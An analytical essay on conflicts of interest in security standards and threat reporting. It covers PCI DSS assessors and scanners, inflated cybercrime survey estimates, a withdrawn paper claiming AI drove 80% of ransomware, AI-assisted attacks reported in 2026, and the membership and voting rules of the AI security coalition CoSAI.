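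American cards still relied on magnetic stripes, and Clarke and Thompson blamed the card industry and the issuing banks for failing to invest. Switching to chip cards would have required merchants to buy new terminals and banks to replace the cards, whereas PCI DSS put most of its direct cost on merchants. A standard-setter that sells no security products can still prefer a remedy that others pay for.

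Clarke also complained that the standard changed only every two years and by unanimous consent, which let any one brand block an improvement. The pace has not changed much, as Verizon counts eleven updates in 21 years. The latest major version, 4.0, took effect in April 2024, and businesses had until 31 March 2025 to comply fully.

### Assessors who sell the repair

The conflict of interest among security vendors is clearest in the assessments. In 2007 the council's rules did not bar assessors from selling clients products to fix the faults they found. One consultant told Schuman that assessments were repetitive work with low profits, and that assessors had to sell something else to earn a higher margin.

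Schuman describes a retail chain that encrypted each card number as soon as a customer swiped the card, leaving it unprotected for a tiny fraction of a second. The chain's assessors wanted a closed-circuit camera at every till to make it harder for intruders to attach a device to the card reader. The standard mentioned only cameras in "sensitive areas". The chain's chief information officer estimated that the cameras would cost $10 million to $15 million, plus $2 million to $3 million a year. As an alternative, the assessors offered a more expensive till system that their own firm sold.

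If this account is accurate, it looks like the overtreatment that Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe among car mechanics. The standard's vague wording made it possible. Schuman also quotes an instruction to remove "all unnecessary functionality" from computers. Wording like this leaves the assessor to decide what is necessary, which gives it more opportunities to sell.

In American Banker's *Conflict-of-Interest Debate Brewing Over PCI Standard*, Litan warns that assessors could widen the scope of an assessment to sell more services. She compares the arrangement to the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, after which regulators made auditors keep their consulting work separate.

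Russo replied that the council had received no complaints from merchants. That is weak evidence, because a merchant that complains risks annoying the firm that decides whether it passes. Schuman found that many retail executives would not speak openly about the standard for similar reasons. Russo argued more convincingly that many merchants wanted one company to do both jobs, since this was easier and probably cheaper than hiring several. Merchants could also make the repairs themselves and ask the assessor to come back. An assessor quoted by American Banker added that a firm that overlooked faults could be liable after a breach and lose its status. This might discourage lenient assessments, but firms face no such risk for finding too many faults.

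There was also a shortage of assessors. Gordon Rapkin, chief executive of the security company Protegrity, told Schuman that he had raised the conflict of interest at a meeting with the card brands. A card executive agreed that it "doesn't sound right" but said that many merchants needed assessing and few firms would do it for the low fees from assessment alone. The brands apparently knew about the conflict and accepted it in order to get merchants assessed.

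Rapkin had his own interest, because Protegrity sells encryption and he disliked rules that let retailers use alternatives. Other critics competed with the assessors. The consultant who described the low margins had no evidence that assessors were deliberately skewing their findings. A later opinion piece in SC Magazine attacked the arrangement but admitted there were few obvious signs of actual conflicts. The public evidence consists of strong incentives and a few detailed complaints, and does not show how often assessors recommended repairs their clients did not need.

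### What the independence rules allow

The PCI Security Standards Council has since tightened its rules without banning the practice. Version 4.0 of its *Qualification Requirements For Qualified Security Assessors (QSA)* (2021) bars an assessor from assessing any company that it controls, that controls it, that shares an owner with it or in which it has invested. It also bans gifts and other inducements to clients or council staff.

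An assessor can still sell a client a firewall and then assess the client's use of it, but it must disclose this in the Report on Compliance, the formal record of the assessment. It must also disclose the client's use of any other security product that it made, owns the rights to, configured or manages. When it recommends its own product as a fix, it must also recommend other options on the market. It may not claim that the standard requires its products, or use its place on the council's list to market services that a client does not need for compliance.

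The rules also require firms to have internal controls that keep their assessors free of conflicts. Since 2021 each firm has needed a written conflict-of-interest policy that requires assessors to disclose possible conflicts when they join and every year afterwards.

The main compromise dates back to at least 2010, when the rules quoted in Pivot Point Security's *When Auditor Independence Becomes Co-Dependence* already contained the duties to disclose and to offer alternatives, in almost the same words. Pivot Point, an audit firm, criticised Trustwave, one of the largest assessors, for buying a company that made web application firewalls, which filter traffic to websites. It asked how a client could know whether its website had passed because it was secure or because it ran a Trustwave firewall. Pivot Point competed for the same sort of work and did not show that Trustwave had favoured its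 firewall customers.

Disclosure helps only readers who can act on it. The Report on Compliance goes to the acquiring bank or the card networks, which could ask for a second opinion, but shoppers never see it. Assessors must also mention other products, and this competition may lower the price. But an assessor who lists three firewalls has already decided that the client needs to buy one, and the list does not show whether the client had a cheaper way to become secure.

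The council has its own financial reason to avoid removing many assessors, because assessment firms pay it an application fee, a fee for each region they work in and an annual training fee for every assessor they employ. But the card brands that own the council would suffer if the assessments were worthless.

### The revocation of 2011

On 3 August 2011 the council revoked the assessor status of a firm called Chief Security Officers (CSO). The council said that CSO had failed to follow processes that "ensure consistency, credibility, competency and professional ethics". It had first told CSO to correct its practices, but the firm had not done so to the council's satisfaction. Dark Reading published an account of the revocation by Richard Mackey, a security consultant.

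CSO could no longer assess merchants or payment software. Clients whose assessments were unfinished had to find another firm. Clients that had already passed kept their status, although the council advised them to have a new assessor review their practices. Mackey pointed out that anyone doing business with those clients could not know whether CSO had missed something.

The council was therefore willing to punish an assessor severely, and Mackey thought the damage to a firm's reputation could ruin its other business too. But the council reportedly punished CSO for how it carried out assessments, so the case does not show how the council would treat a firm that did careful work but recommended too many of its own products. A single revocation also does not show how many poor assessors remained on the list.

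The milder penalty is "remediation", in which an assessor keeps working while it corrects its faults. The PCI Security Standards Council's *QSA Remediation Statement* gives examples of these faults, from late insurance renewals to missing documentation in a series of reports. It also expresses "full confidence" in every assessor listed on the council's website, including those in remediation, so it gives merchants little help in choosing one.

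### A shop built to fail

Rahaman and colleagues ran a more direct test of the approved scanning vendors, of which there were 97 in April 2019. They built an online shop with a working catalogue, customer accounts and checkout, and planted 35 security flaws in it. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those 29 before getting a certificate.

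The researchers then hired six scanning services as an ordinary shop would. Four had the council's approval, and two sold scans without it. Each service first scanned the shop with all the flaws in place. The researchers fixed only what the service told them to fix, asked for another scan and repeated this until they had a certificate. They then counted the detectable flaws that remained.

| Scanner | Approved by the council | Price | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
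|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 |
| 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 |
| 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 |

All six services certified a shop that was still insecure. Even the best left flaws in the login pages that could let an attacker send commands to the database. A higher price did not guarantee a stricter scan. Scanner 4 used the same scanning system as Scanner 1 for a sixth of the price, and the cheapest approved service left fewer flaws than either.

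Some of these failures were understandable, because flaws in a website's own code are hard to find from outside, and specialised web scanners missed most of them too. Issuing a certificate after finding a flaw is harder to excuse. All six services detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should have meant automatic failure under the council's guidance, but only two required a fix. Rahaman and colleagues point out that a lenient scanner may attract more customers, but their experiment did not test whether that incentive, poor software or carelessness explained the results.

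Strict scanning also created unnecessary work. The best scanner misread how the shop let customers switch currencies and reported a flaw that did not exist, so the researchers had to change harmless code to get their certificate.

The researchers studied only six services, choosing ones that looked reputable and that they could afford. This sample cannot show how the whole industry performs or whether approved scanners are better than unapproved ones. The study also did not cover the assessors who visit large merchants.

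The researchers next checked 1,203 real websites that took card payments. To avoid disrupting live shops, they used only 17 gentle tests, such as reading a site's security certificate. Of these sites, 1,031, or 86%, had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification, and 520 had two or more. Much of this comes from one test, which 760 sites failed because the page loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. More obviously dangerous flaws were less common: 169 sites did not switch visitors to an encrypted connection, and 59 left a database open to connections from the internet.

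Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because the sites' banks should have required one, but did not check each site's certificate. Some sites may have sent their banks nothing, or sent reports that nobody read. The 86% is therefore better evidence of a failure in the system as a whole than of a failure in the scanners.

When the researchers sent the council their results, it passed the paper to the companies that run its own tests of scanning vendors, and said it kept changing those tests so that vendors could not learn them. It also said it warned or removed vendors after feedback from their customers. But a merchant that has passed too easily is unlikely to complain, so customer feedback will mostly reveal vendors that are slow, expensive or strict. Buying scans anonymously for a deliberately insecure shop, as the researchers did, would reveal the lenient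 ones.

### Breaches at certified companies

Hannaford Brothers, an American supermarket chain, received its PCI certificate on 28 February 2008. It had learned the day before, according to documents Clarke described at the 2009 hearing, that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. Hackers had put malicious software on servers at every store, where it copied card data as customers paid. In 2013 thieves took the details of 40 million cards from Target, a retailer that also had PCI certification.

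Such cases angered Congress. CU Times' *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (2009) reported that lawmakers suggested federal legislation if the industry could not police its own fraud risks. At the hearing, Clarke said the standard was not worthless but compliance was not enough to keep a company secure, and the card companies agreed.

The usual defence is that a certificate describes a single moment. Verizon's 2015 report on the standard, quoted in Digital Transactions, said that an assessment proves only that a company could show compliance "at that moment" for the systems the assessor had sampled. Troy Leach, then the council's chief technology officer, told Digital Transactions that security had to be part of an organisation's culture. The defence is plausible because 80% of the organisations in Verizon's report failed when Verizon checked them between annual assessments.

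It may also explain part of the Hannaford case. Schuman notes that a compliance letter often describes a company as it was when the assessor finished work, perhaps several months earlier. The hackers may have broken in between the assessment and the letter. If they were already inside during the assessment, either Hannaford met a standard that did not stop them or its assessor missed something. In each case, a bank that relied on the new certificate would have been badly misled.

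Some defenders of the standard argue that a company that suffers a breach cannot have been fully compliant at the time. By that reasoning, no breach can count as evidence against the standard, which is the problem Herley identified in claims that a defence is necessary. PCI DSS had 12 main requirements and 79 more detailed ones when Rahaman and colleagues studied it, so investigators who search a breached network in hindsight will nearly always find that the company had broken one of them. They might find the same at a company that nobody had attacked.

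### Does the standard reduce theft?

PCI DSS has made companies spend more on security. One retail executive told Schuman that nobody would have approved a $4 million security budget without "the hammer of compliance". Schuman wrote that very few people in retail doubted that the standard had improved security, though he thought the improvement was slight and had come with considerable frustration.

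Figures on compliance are easier to find than figures on theft, and most come from Verizon's own assessment business. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reports that 48.4% of the organisations Verizon inspected were fully compliant in 2015, 55.4% in 2016 and 52.5% in 2017. Verizon's database then held about 2,400 assessment reports going back to 2012. By 2019 the rate had fallen to 27.9%, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report key insights* reports that only about half of organisations could keep up regular testing of their systems.

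These figures come from Verizon's clients, who are not a random sample of merchants. The compliance rate could fall because companies became careless, because assessors became stricter or because Verizon's mix of clients changed. Verizon also sells help with compliance, so a low rate is good for its business, though that does not make the figures wrong. Above all, the figures measure only compliance with the standard and cannot show whether compliance prevents theft.

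Van Oosten told eWEEK in 2018 that Verizon had also found that only 8.4% of organisations with a confirmed breach of card data had been meeting Requirement 10, which covers tracking and monitoring access to their systems. On its own, this figure doesn't show that monitoring works, because it lacks a comparison group. The requirement would look valuable if 70% of similar companies that escaped a breach met it, but useless if only 8% did. Even a large gap might arise because companies that monitor access also do many other things well.

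A figure from Visa has the same problem. In 2007 American Banker reported that small businesses had been the source of 80% of the data thefts that Visa had identified since the start of 2005. Small merchants rarely have to pay for an on-site assessment, but the figure does not show that assessments protect large merchants, because most merchants are small. If small businesses made up 85% of all merchants, then 80% of the thefts would mean that a small merchant was nearly 30% less likely to suffer one than a large merchant.

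A full test of the standard would need merchants that take cards but do not have to follow it, and the networks' contracts leave almost none. The effect of on-site assessments would be easier to measure. A merchant with 6.1 million transactions a year must pay for an assessment, while one with 5.9 million may not have to, and the two are otherwise likely to be similar. If assessments prevent theft, breaches should be less common just above 6 million transactions than just below. The card networks could make this comparison by matching their transaction counts with their records of breaches.

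## Do security vendors exaggerate the threats they defend against?

The card networks' records could show how often thieves steal card data. Most other computer crime leaves no such central record, so people who write about threats have to rely on surveys, counts of noticed incidents, or vendors' reports. Each of these can make a danger look larger than it is, so a vendor may repeat an inflated figure without having invented it.

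### How one answer can add a billion dollars

To estimate what a crime costs a whole country, researchers usually ask a sample of people what they lost and then scale up the answers:

estimated total loss = (population ÷ respondents) × sum of reported losses

Suppose a survey of 5,000 people is used to estimate losses across a population of 200 million. Each respondent represents 40,000 people, so one person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 adds $1 billion to the estimate.

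A single answer can distort the estimate more in a smaller survey. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people, in which each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the estimated total. One claim of $50,000 adds $10 billion, and one person who reports losing $7,500 to phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) adds $1.5 billion.

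One or two bad answers have distorted estimates from real surveys. In the Federal Reserve's 1983 survey of household finances, one wrongly recorded answer raised the estimate of US household wealth by $1 trillion, or about 10%. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, discarded two answers from its identity theft survey because one did not describe identity theft and the other contradicted the record. The FTC estimated losses of $15.6 billion, and the two answers would have added $37.3 billion. Its estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so the apparent dip in 2006 may be due entirely to someone checking two of almost 5,000 answers.

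### Why the errors do not cancel

Overstatements and understatements in victims' reported losses don't necessarily cancel out, because a loss cannot be less than zero. A victim who lost $500 can understate the loss by at most $500 but overstate it by any amount. If that victim's answer is recorded as $50,000, the error is $49,500, and 99 other victims who each lost $500 would have to report losing nothing to cancel it.

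Nobody knows the true cost of cybercrime, so these errors are hard to catch. Surveys of sexual behaviour have the same weakness, but their results can be checked because in a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, both sexes must have the same average number of heterosexual partners. Yet men report between three and nine times as many as women do. Florêncio and Herley cite research that traces most of the gap to a very small group of men who claim 100 partners or more. Among the 90% of respondents who report fewer than 20, the gap almost disappears. A few exaggerated answers can therefore make the average badly wrong even when most people answer more or less truthfully.

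Cybercrime losses are also very uneven, which gives a few answers enormous weight. Florêncio and Herley describe this with the Pareto distribution, a standard model of inequality, in which the top fraction P of people account for a share W of the total:

W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer the power-law exponent α is to 2, the more unequal the distribution. For American household wealth, α is about 2.32, so the richest 1% hold 0.01^(0.32/1.32), or about 33%, of the wealth. Reported phishing losses seem more concentrated. In a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner, the median loss was $200 and the mean was $857, which implies that the top 1% of victims suffered 59% of the losses.

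Most respondents to surveys of cybercrime losses were never victims. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, the loss estimate depends on 20 people. If their losses are distributed as unevenly as American wealth, one of the 20 will account for nearly half of the total. The research firm Javelin surveyed 4,000 people about identity theft, but only about three of them had been victims of phishing.

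Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey. Suppose 1% of a population are victims, and half of them respond but only a tenth of everyone else does. Victims will then make up 4.8% of the responses, nearly five times their true share. Some people also lie. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely claim to be, up to half of the reported cases could be false. A larger survey does not solve this, because it reaches more liars as well as more victims.

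Estimates can be unreliable even when no vendor is involved. The FTC had nothing to sell, but its estimates still swung by tens of billions of dollars. The public claims that Florêncio and Herley collected also don't consistently rise with commercial interest. The lowest, $560 million in losses in 2009, came from a fellow at Cisco, which sells security products. The highest, about $1 trillion in criminal revenue, came from the chief security officer of AT&T. Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which also sells security products, and they argued that the popular figures should not be trusted.

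A commercial interest matters more when someone has to decide whether to check a figure. When the FTC estimated losses from identity theft, it checked the two strangest survey answers and discarded them, which cut the estimate by about 70%. A company that sells protection against identity theft would have less reason to check answers that raised the estimate.

Florêncio and Herley propose ignoring any survey that does not disclose its method, and any loss estimate that gives a mean without a median or some other measure of concentration. A standards committee could easily adopt this rule. It would exclude most of the cybercrime surveys that Florêncio and Herley examined, because most published only a mean or a total.

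### How a paper found AI behind 80% of ransomware

Counting incidents avoids some of these problems, but someone still has to classify each incident. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI was driving 80% of ransomware attacks, in which malicious software locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Michael Siegel and Sander Zeijlemaker worked at a cybersecurity research centre at MIT's Sloan business school. The other two authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them co-founded it.

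The exact figure was 80.83%, or 2,272 of 2,811 attacks. The paper labelled eight criminal groups as AI users and counted all their attacks in 2024, without examining individual attacks for signs of AI. The groups were LockBit (815 attacks), RansomHub (548), Akira (314), Black Basta (189), ALPHV (155), Cactus (93), DragonForce (84) and FunkSec (74). One of the paper's tables swaps the figures for Black Basta and ALPHV, which does not change the total.

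Calling a group an AI user is a weak basis for calling all of its attacks AI-driven. LockBit, the largest of the eight, rents its ransomware to outside criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks. CISA's *Understanding Ransomware Threat Actors* (2023), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency and partners including agencies in six other countries, reports that these affiliates are unconnected and their methods vary significantly. If one affiliate used a chatbot to write an email, that would not show whether the other 814 attacks involved AI.

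Siegel and colleagues cite the same advisory as their source for LockBit, but it does not report that LockBit used AI. Its only mention of AI is a warning, in general advice to employers, that systems such as ChatGPT make fraudulent emails harder to recognise.

The claim about FunkSec has a better source. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) reports that the group's operators "appear to use AI-assisted malware development". Check Point is a security vendor, and its wording is more cautious than that of the academic paper that cites it. But FunkSec was the smallest of the eight groups. Check Point Research also found that the group emerged in late 2024, whereas Siegel and colleagues attribute 34 attacks in 2023 to it.

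For Akira, the paper cites a web page whose title warns that the group is "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". A prediction about 2025 is not evidence about attacks in 2024. The sources for the other five groups are three more American government advisories, an account by the vendor Darktrace of how it stopped one Cactus infection, and a page from the vendor Halcyon about a DragonForce attack on one company. The headline figure falls quickly as the groups with poor evidence come out:

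| Groups that count as AI users | Attacks | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, as in the paper | 2,272 | 80.8% |
| All except LockBit | 1,457 | 51.8% |
| All except LockBit and Akira | 1,143 | 40.7% |
| FunkSec only | 74 | 2.6% |

Even if all five remaining sources reported AI use, the share would be about half what the paper claimed. If none did, it would be 2.6%. Both figures are high estimates because they still count every attack by a group as AI-driven.

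The paper presents 2,811 as the total number of ransomware attacks its authors recorded, but a later table lists ten groups whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly that number. The 80.83% therefore seems to be the share of attacks by eight of these ten groups, with all other groups left out. The remaining two are Play, with 340 attacks, and Medusa, with 199. The table's title describes all ten as "AI associated", which would make the share 100%.

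### Old tricks with a new label

The paper uses the term AI loosely. It describes WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017, as AI-powered because they spread with little human help, but computer worms had already been spreading automatically for decades. The paper also lists malware that keeps changing its own code to avoid detection, another technique much older than today's AI.

The paper also says that LockBit 3.0 uses AI models to choose the best time to attack and turns off security software without human direction. CISA describes more ordinary methods. Affiliates got in through phishing, stolen passwords, remote-access services and known software flaws, some dating from 2018. They then disabled security software with free tools that have legitimate uses, such as GMER and Process Hacker, and in some cases with a short script called 123.bat.

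The difference matters to a buyer because the two sources recommend different defenses. CISA's advice includes prompt software updates, a second login check that phishing cannot defeat, and offline backups. Siegel and colleagues agree that many attacks exploit basic weaknesses such as unpatched software, but they recommend using AI to fix them. They also recommend AI-driven "risk quantification", citing a post on Safe Security's own blog. A standard that relied on the paper's account of the threat could easily end up requiring the kind of product that security vendors sell.

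### The withdrawal

The figure spread for months before anyone challenged it effectively. *When Ransomware Meets AI*, an article in the trade publication SecureWorld, called AI "today's norm in ransomware attacks". Readers had reason to trust a number with MIT's name on it, and few would have added up the tables.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who tracks many of the groups, then called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as an AI user, and that it treated Emotet, malware that had been gone for years, as AI-driven. In a blog post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, he argued that companies that investigate attacks still blame stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. Investigators see only the cases that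 clients bring them, so their cases aren't a random sample either, but they are at least evidence of how attackers got in.

MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". It also gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title, Techzine reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* later described the withdrawal as temporary.

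Siegel told reporters that the authors were working on a new version as fast as they could. He said the main points were that criminals' use of AI was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could start preparing now. These points are reasonable, but the paper led with a different claim. Its subtitle was "When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven", and its summary stated the 80% as fact. If researchers still need to find a way to measure criminals' use of AI, the paper had no basis for a figure with two decimal places.

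There was also a dispute about disclosure. Techzine reports that critics saw a possible conflict of interest because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. Beaumont alleged more narrowly that they sat on the company's technical advisory board. Members of such a board do not run the company, but they may still gain if it does well. The paper's title page shows that two of its authors worked for Safe Security, but the paper does not mention any advisory role. Neither TechRadar nor Techzine reports a reply from Siegel on this point.

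Every error that affected the paper's headline figure made it larger, and nobody involved in the paper would have gained from finding a smaller figure. The errors do not prove that Safe Security's interests shaped the result, because academics with no commercial ties also make mistakes, and AI was a fashionable subject in 2025.

ESET, one of the antivirus makers that NSS Labs sued, made a different mistake the same year. It announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, but the software was a prototype built by researchers at New York University, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. ESET replied that its findings remained valid because the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is true of the software, but no criminal had attacked anyone with it, so ESET had mistaken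 good evidence of what AI could do for evidence of criminal activity. The prototype did show how cheap such attacks could become, at about 70 cents each with a commercial AI service and nothing for the model itself with a free one.

### What commercial threat reports leave out

Vendors' reports can mislead even when each one is accurate. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2021), in *A tale of two cybers*, argue that commercial firms look at only some threats and publish only some of what they find. Both choices favour sophisticated attacks on prominent victims, because such victims can pay for expensive protection and reports about them attract similar customers.

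Suppose there are 1,000 targeted attacks in a year, 100 on banks and ministries and 900 on small charities and activists. A vendor that works mainly for banks and ministries notices 80 of the attacks on them and 9 of the others. It publishes reports on 40 of the 80 and 3 of the 9. Banks and ministries then feature in 93% of its reports, although they suffered only 10% of the attacks. A committee that drafts a standard from these reports will worry about the wrong attackers, even if every statement in the reports is true.

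To test the argument, Maschmeyer and colleagues compiled a dataset of public threat reports from commercial firms and independent research centres, and used case studies to trace firms' reporting on operations against civil society. They found that commercial reports neglected these threats, and concluded that such reporting serves as advertising as much as intelligence. Deibert, a co-author, runs the Citizen Lab, a Toronto research centre that investigates attacks on activists and journalists, so he has his own interest in drawing attention to such attacks. Still, the pattern would be hard to explain without considering who pays for the firms' services.

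This bias makes some threats look bigger and hides those facing people with no money to spend on security. AI security standards could have the same gap if the evidence behind them comes mostly from large companies that buy AI firewalls.

Criminals also select what the public sees. Many ransomware groups run leak sites, where they name victims and publish stolen files. Researchers often use these sites to count attacks, but the sites leave out victims who paid quickly. LockBit, for example, names only those who refuse to pay, according to CISA. The sites can also list attacks that never happened. The French cybersecurity agency handled 80 alerts about LockBit between July 2020 and mid-2023 and could neither confirm nor rule out a breach in about 13% of them. Check Point Research found that many of the files FunkSec published came from older leaks, which casts doubt on the group's claim of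 more than 85 victims in one month.

Official counts have limits too. LockBit made up 16% of the ransomware incidents that American state and local governments reported in 2022, 22% of those that Canada could attribute to a group, and 27% of those that the French agency tracked. The gang may have been more active in some places, or the agencies may have seen different kinds of victims. Any single worldwide percentage, including a vendor's, hides this variation.

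### What officials reported in late 2026

The withdrawn paper was wrong about 2024, but the danger it warned of later grew. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the NCSC said the attackers combined automated tools with cheap AI models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to commercial models.

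On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, December 2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). The daily rate was therefore at least about eight times that of the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator's count doesn't show how many did. A single break-in at a company that serves many others can also lead to a large number of reports.

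The British, American and Japanese bodies do not sell security products, so their warnings deserve more weight than a vendor's. They still have some interest in exaggerating, because a police force or security agency can use a rising threat to argue for a bigger budget. Florêncio and Herley quote other researchers who list both law enforcement agencies and security vendors among those with a vested interest in reporting too much or too little. But these bodies have separate budgets and sources of information, so it would be a strange coincidence if all of them had exaggerated in the same few weeks.

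Vendors who warned about AI-assisted attacks can fairly say they were right. Anyone who dismissed every vendor's claim after the MIT affair would have been poorly prepared for the autumn of 2026.

The NCSC's findings are less helpful to vendors selling new kinds of defence. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. A company could accept these findings and still reasonably spend its money on software updates and better login checks. A vendor that argues from "AI-assisted attacks are rising" to "you need an AI security product" must supply separate evidence for the second claim.

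### When the developer of the danger sells the defence

AI developers have a more complicated interest than antivirus companies, which gain when people fear viruses but do not make the viruses. An AI developer that warns about its own model's hacking skills is also advertising how capable the model is, and customers can use the same skills to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

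Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was in this position in April 2026. It announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, warned that its ability to find and exploit software flaws would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and restricted access to it. Sceptics could see this as marketing, since claiming that a product is too powerful to sell freely can be effective advertising. A restricted release also gives the chosen organisations a head start and makes others want the same access.

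On the other hand, the restriction cost Anthropic sales to everyone it kept out, while its competitors were free to sell to them. That makes the warning more credible than one that costs nothing, such as a blog post about rising threats. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic exaggerated the threat, because a company might accept lower sales for a few months in return for a reputation that lasts for years.

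The better test is whether outsiders can check the claims without relying on the developer. Claims about a model's hacking ability are easier to check than most of the figures that security vendors publish. If a developer announces that its model has found a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can look for the flaw themselves, but nobody outside a vendor can check its count of blocked attacks.

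In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK that effectively halved the strength of its keys. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that would be safe from quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years without finding the attack. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 worth of computing.

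*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reported that HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. They were about the best outside check available, because they understood HAWK better than anyone and had a strong reason to defend it, yet they accepted the result almost at once. No one had deployed HAWK, so the discovery harmed nobody and protected future users.

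This is strong evidence that Mythos Preview could do expert work in cryptography, but only indirect evidence for what Anthropic claimed in April about ordinary software, which requires different skills. The result also came from a model working with a researcher and a large budget, and most criminals have neither the expertise nor the patience for that.

A correct claim about what a model can do also doesn't show how often attackers will use it. The attackers the NCSC described in November used cheap open models and resold access, and their methods were not new. The restrictions may have kept them from getting the most capable models, in which case Anthropic's caution in April did some good. Or they may not have needed such models, because so many of their victims had still not installed last year's updates. Investigators could help tell these explanations apart by recording which model an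 attacker used and whether the attack would have worked without it.

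## Which industry groups write AI security standards, and what do their members sell?

Several industry groups are now deciding which of these threats companies should prepare for and what defences they should have. Some charge members for a vote, some rely on volunteers, and some began as one company's project. Many of their members sell AI models, security products or advice, and so could gain from the groups' decisions.

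### A coalition with paid votes

Google announced the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) in July 2024. Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* quotes Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, saying "it's not an executive order, it's not a regulation". CoSAI lists fourteen founding sponsors. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM sell cloud computing and security services as well as AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere sell AI models, Nvidia and Intel sell chips, and Cisco, Wiz and Chainguard sell security products. The other two are GenLab, a small firm, and PayPal, a payments company that looks most like an ordinary buyer of these products.

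CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) reported more than 45 partner organisations. The coalition's premier sponsors by then included the security vendor Palo Alto Networks and the consulting and audit firm EY.

CoSAI belongs to OASIS Open, an international standards consortium that supplies CoSAI's basic rules. The *Join Us* page on CoSAI's site lists yearly dues of $2,600 for a company with fewer than ten employees, $31,500 for one with 2,000 or more, and $70,000 for a premier sponsor. Universities, local government agencies and non-profit trade associations pay $1,300.

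Under OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), each sponsor can appoint one voting member of the Project Governing Board, which approves CoSAI's official documents. A nine-person start-up can therefore buy the same vote for $2,600 that costs Google $70,000. The one-vote limit stops a rich company from buying extra votes, but organisations that don't pay share a single seat, held by a representative of the Technical Steering Committee. If 45 sponsors took up their seats, the organisations that don't pay would have one vote in 46 between them.

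The Technical Steering Committee oversees the drafting. Under procedures that CoSAI (2024) has since updated, premier and founding sponsors can each appoint one member, while people from outside the sponsors get at most one seat per working group. With four working groups now, if all fourteen founders used their seats and outsiders filled four more, the committee would have 18 members and a majority would be ten. The founders could pass a document without any outside votes, while the outsiders would need six founders to pass anything. Premier sponsors that joined later can add to the sponsors' majority. Employees of large vendors chair both the coalition's board (Google and Cisco) and the committee (IBM and Anthropic).

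Drafting is much more open than voting. Anyone can join a working group without paying, propose changes on the code-sharing site GitHub and read the archived discussions, although substantial contributions require a signed licence agreement. Anyone proposing a major change should allow at least seven working days for comments. Most drafting decisions then pass by "lazy consensus", meaning silence counts as agreement. When a document is finished, the committee and the board get five days to review it, the committee votes, and the board has another three to five days to object. OASIS also requires 14 days' notice to contributors before the board approves an official release.

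A customer can therefore object to a clause in public, and a critic can later look up who proposed it. But treating silence as agreement favours organisations that can pay someone to read every draft. A private hospital with 3,000 staff would also have to pay $31,500 a year to vote.

### What CoSAI's members must disclose

CoSAI's committee procedures do not require members to disclose what their employers sell or which drafts would help sell it. OASIS's *Policies & Guidelines* page lists a conflict-of-interest policy, but describes it as covering directors, officers and people with a financial interest in OASIS's own transactions. That description does not cover an engineer who drafts a requirement that only their employer's product meets. By contrast, AMTSO requires antivirus vendors to disclose some conflicts of interest, and the payment-card council requires card-security assessors to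 do so.

Readers can usually work out a contributor's employer from public records, and most know roughly what Google or Cisco sells. It is harder to find out what a smaller vendor sells, or what investments and consulting contracts a contributor has.

CoSAI bans sales pitches at its meetings, but on its membership page it promises sponsors product showcases and a chance to "attract prospects" by promoting their work on its website. These benefits are consistent with the ban, which protects members from each other's salespeople. But companies that join partly to find customers have a reason to care which defences the coalition recommends.

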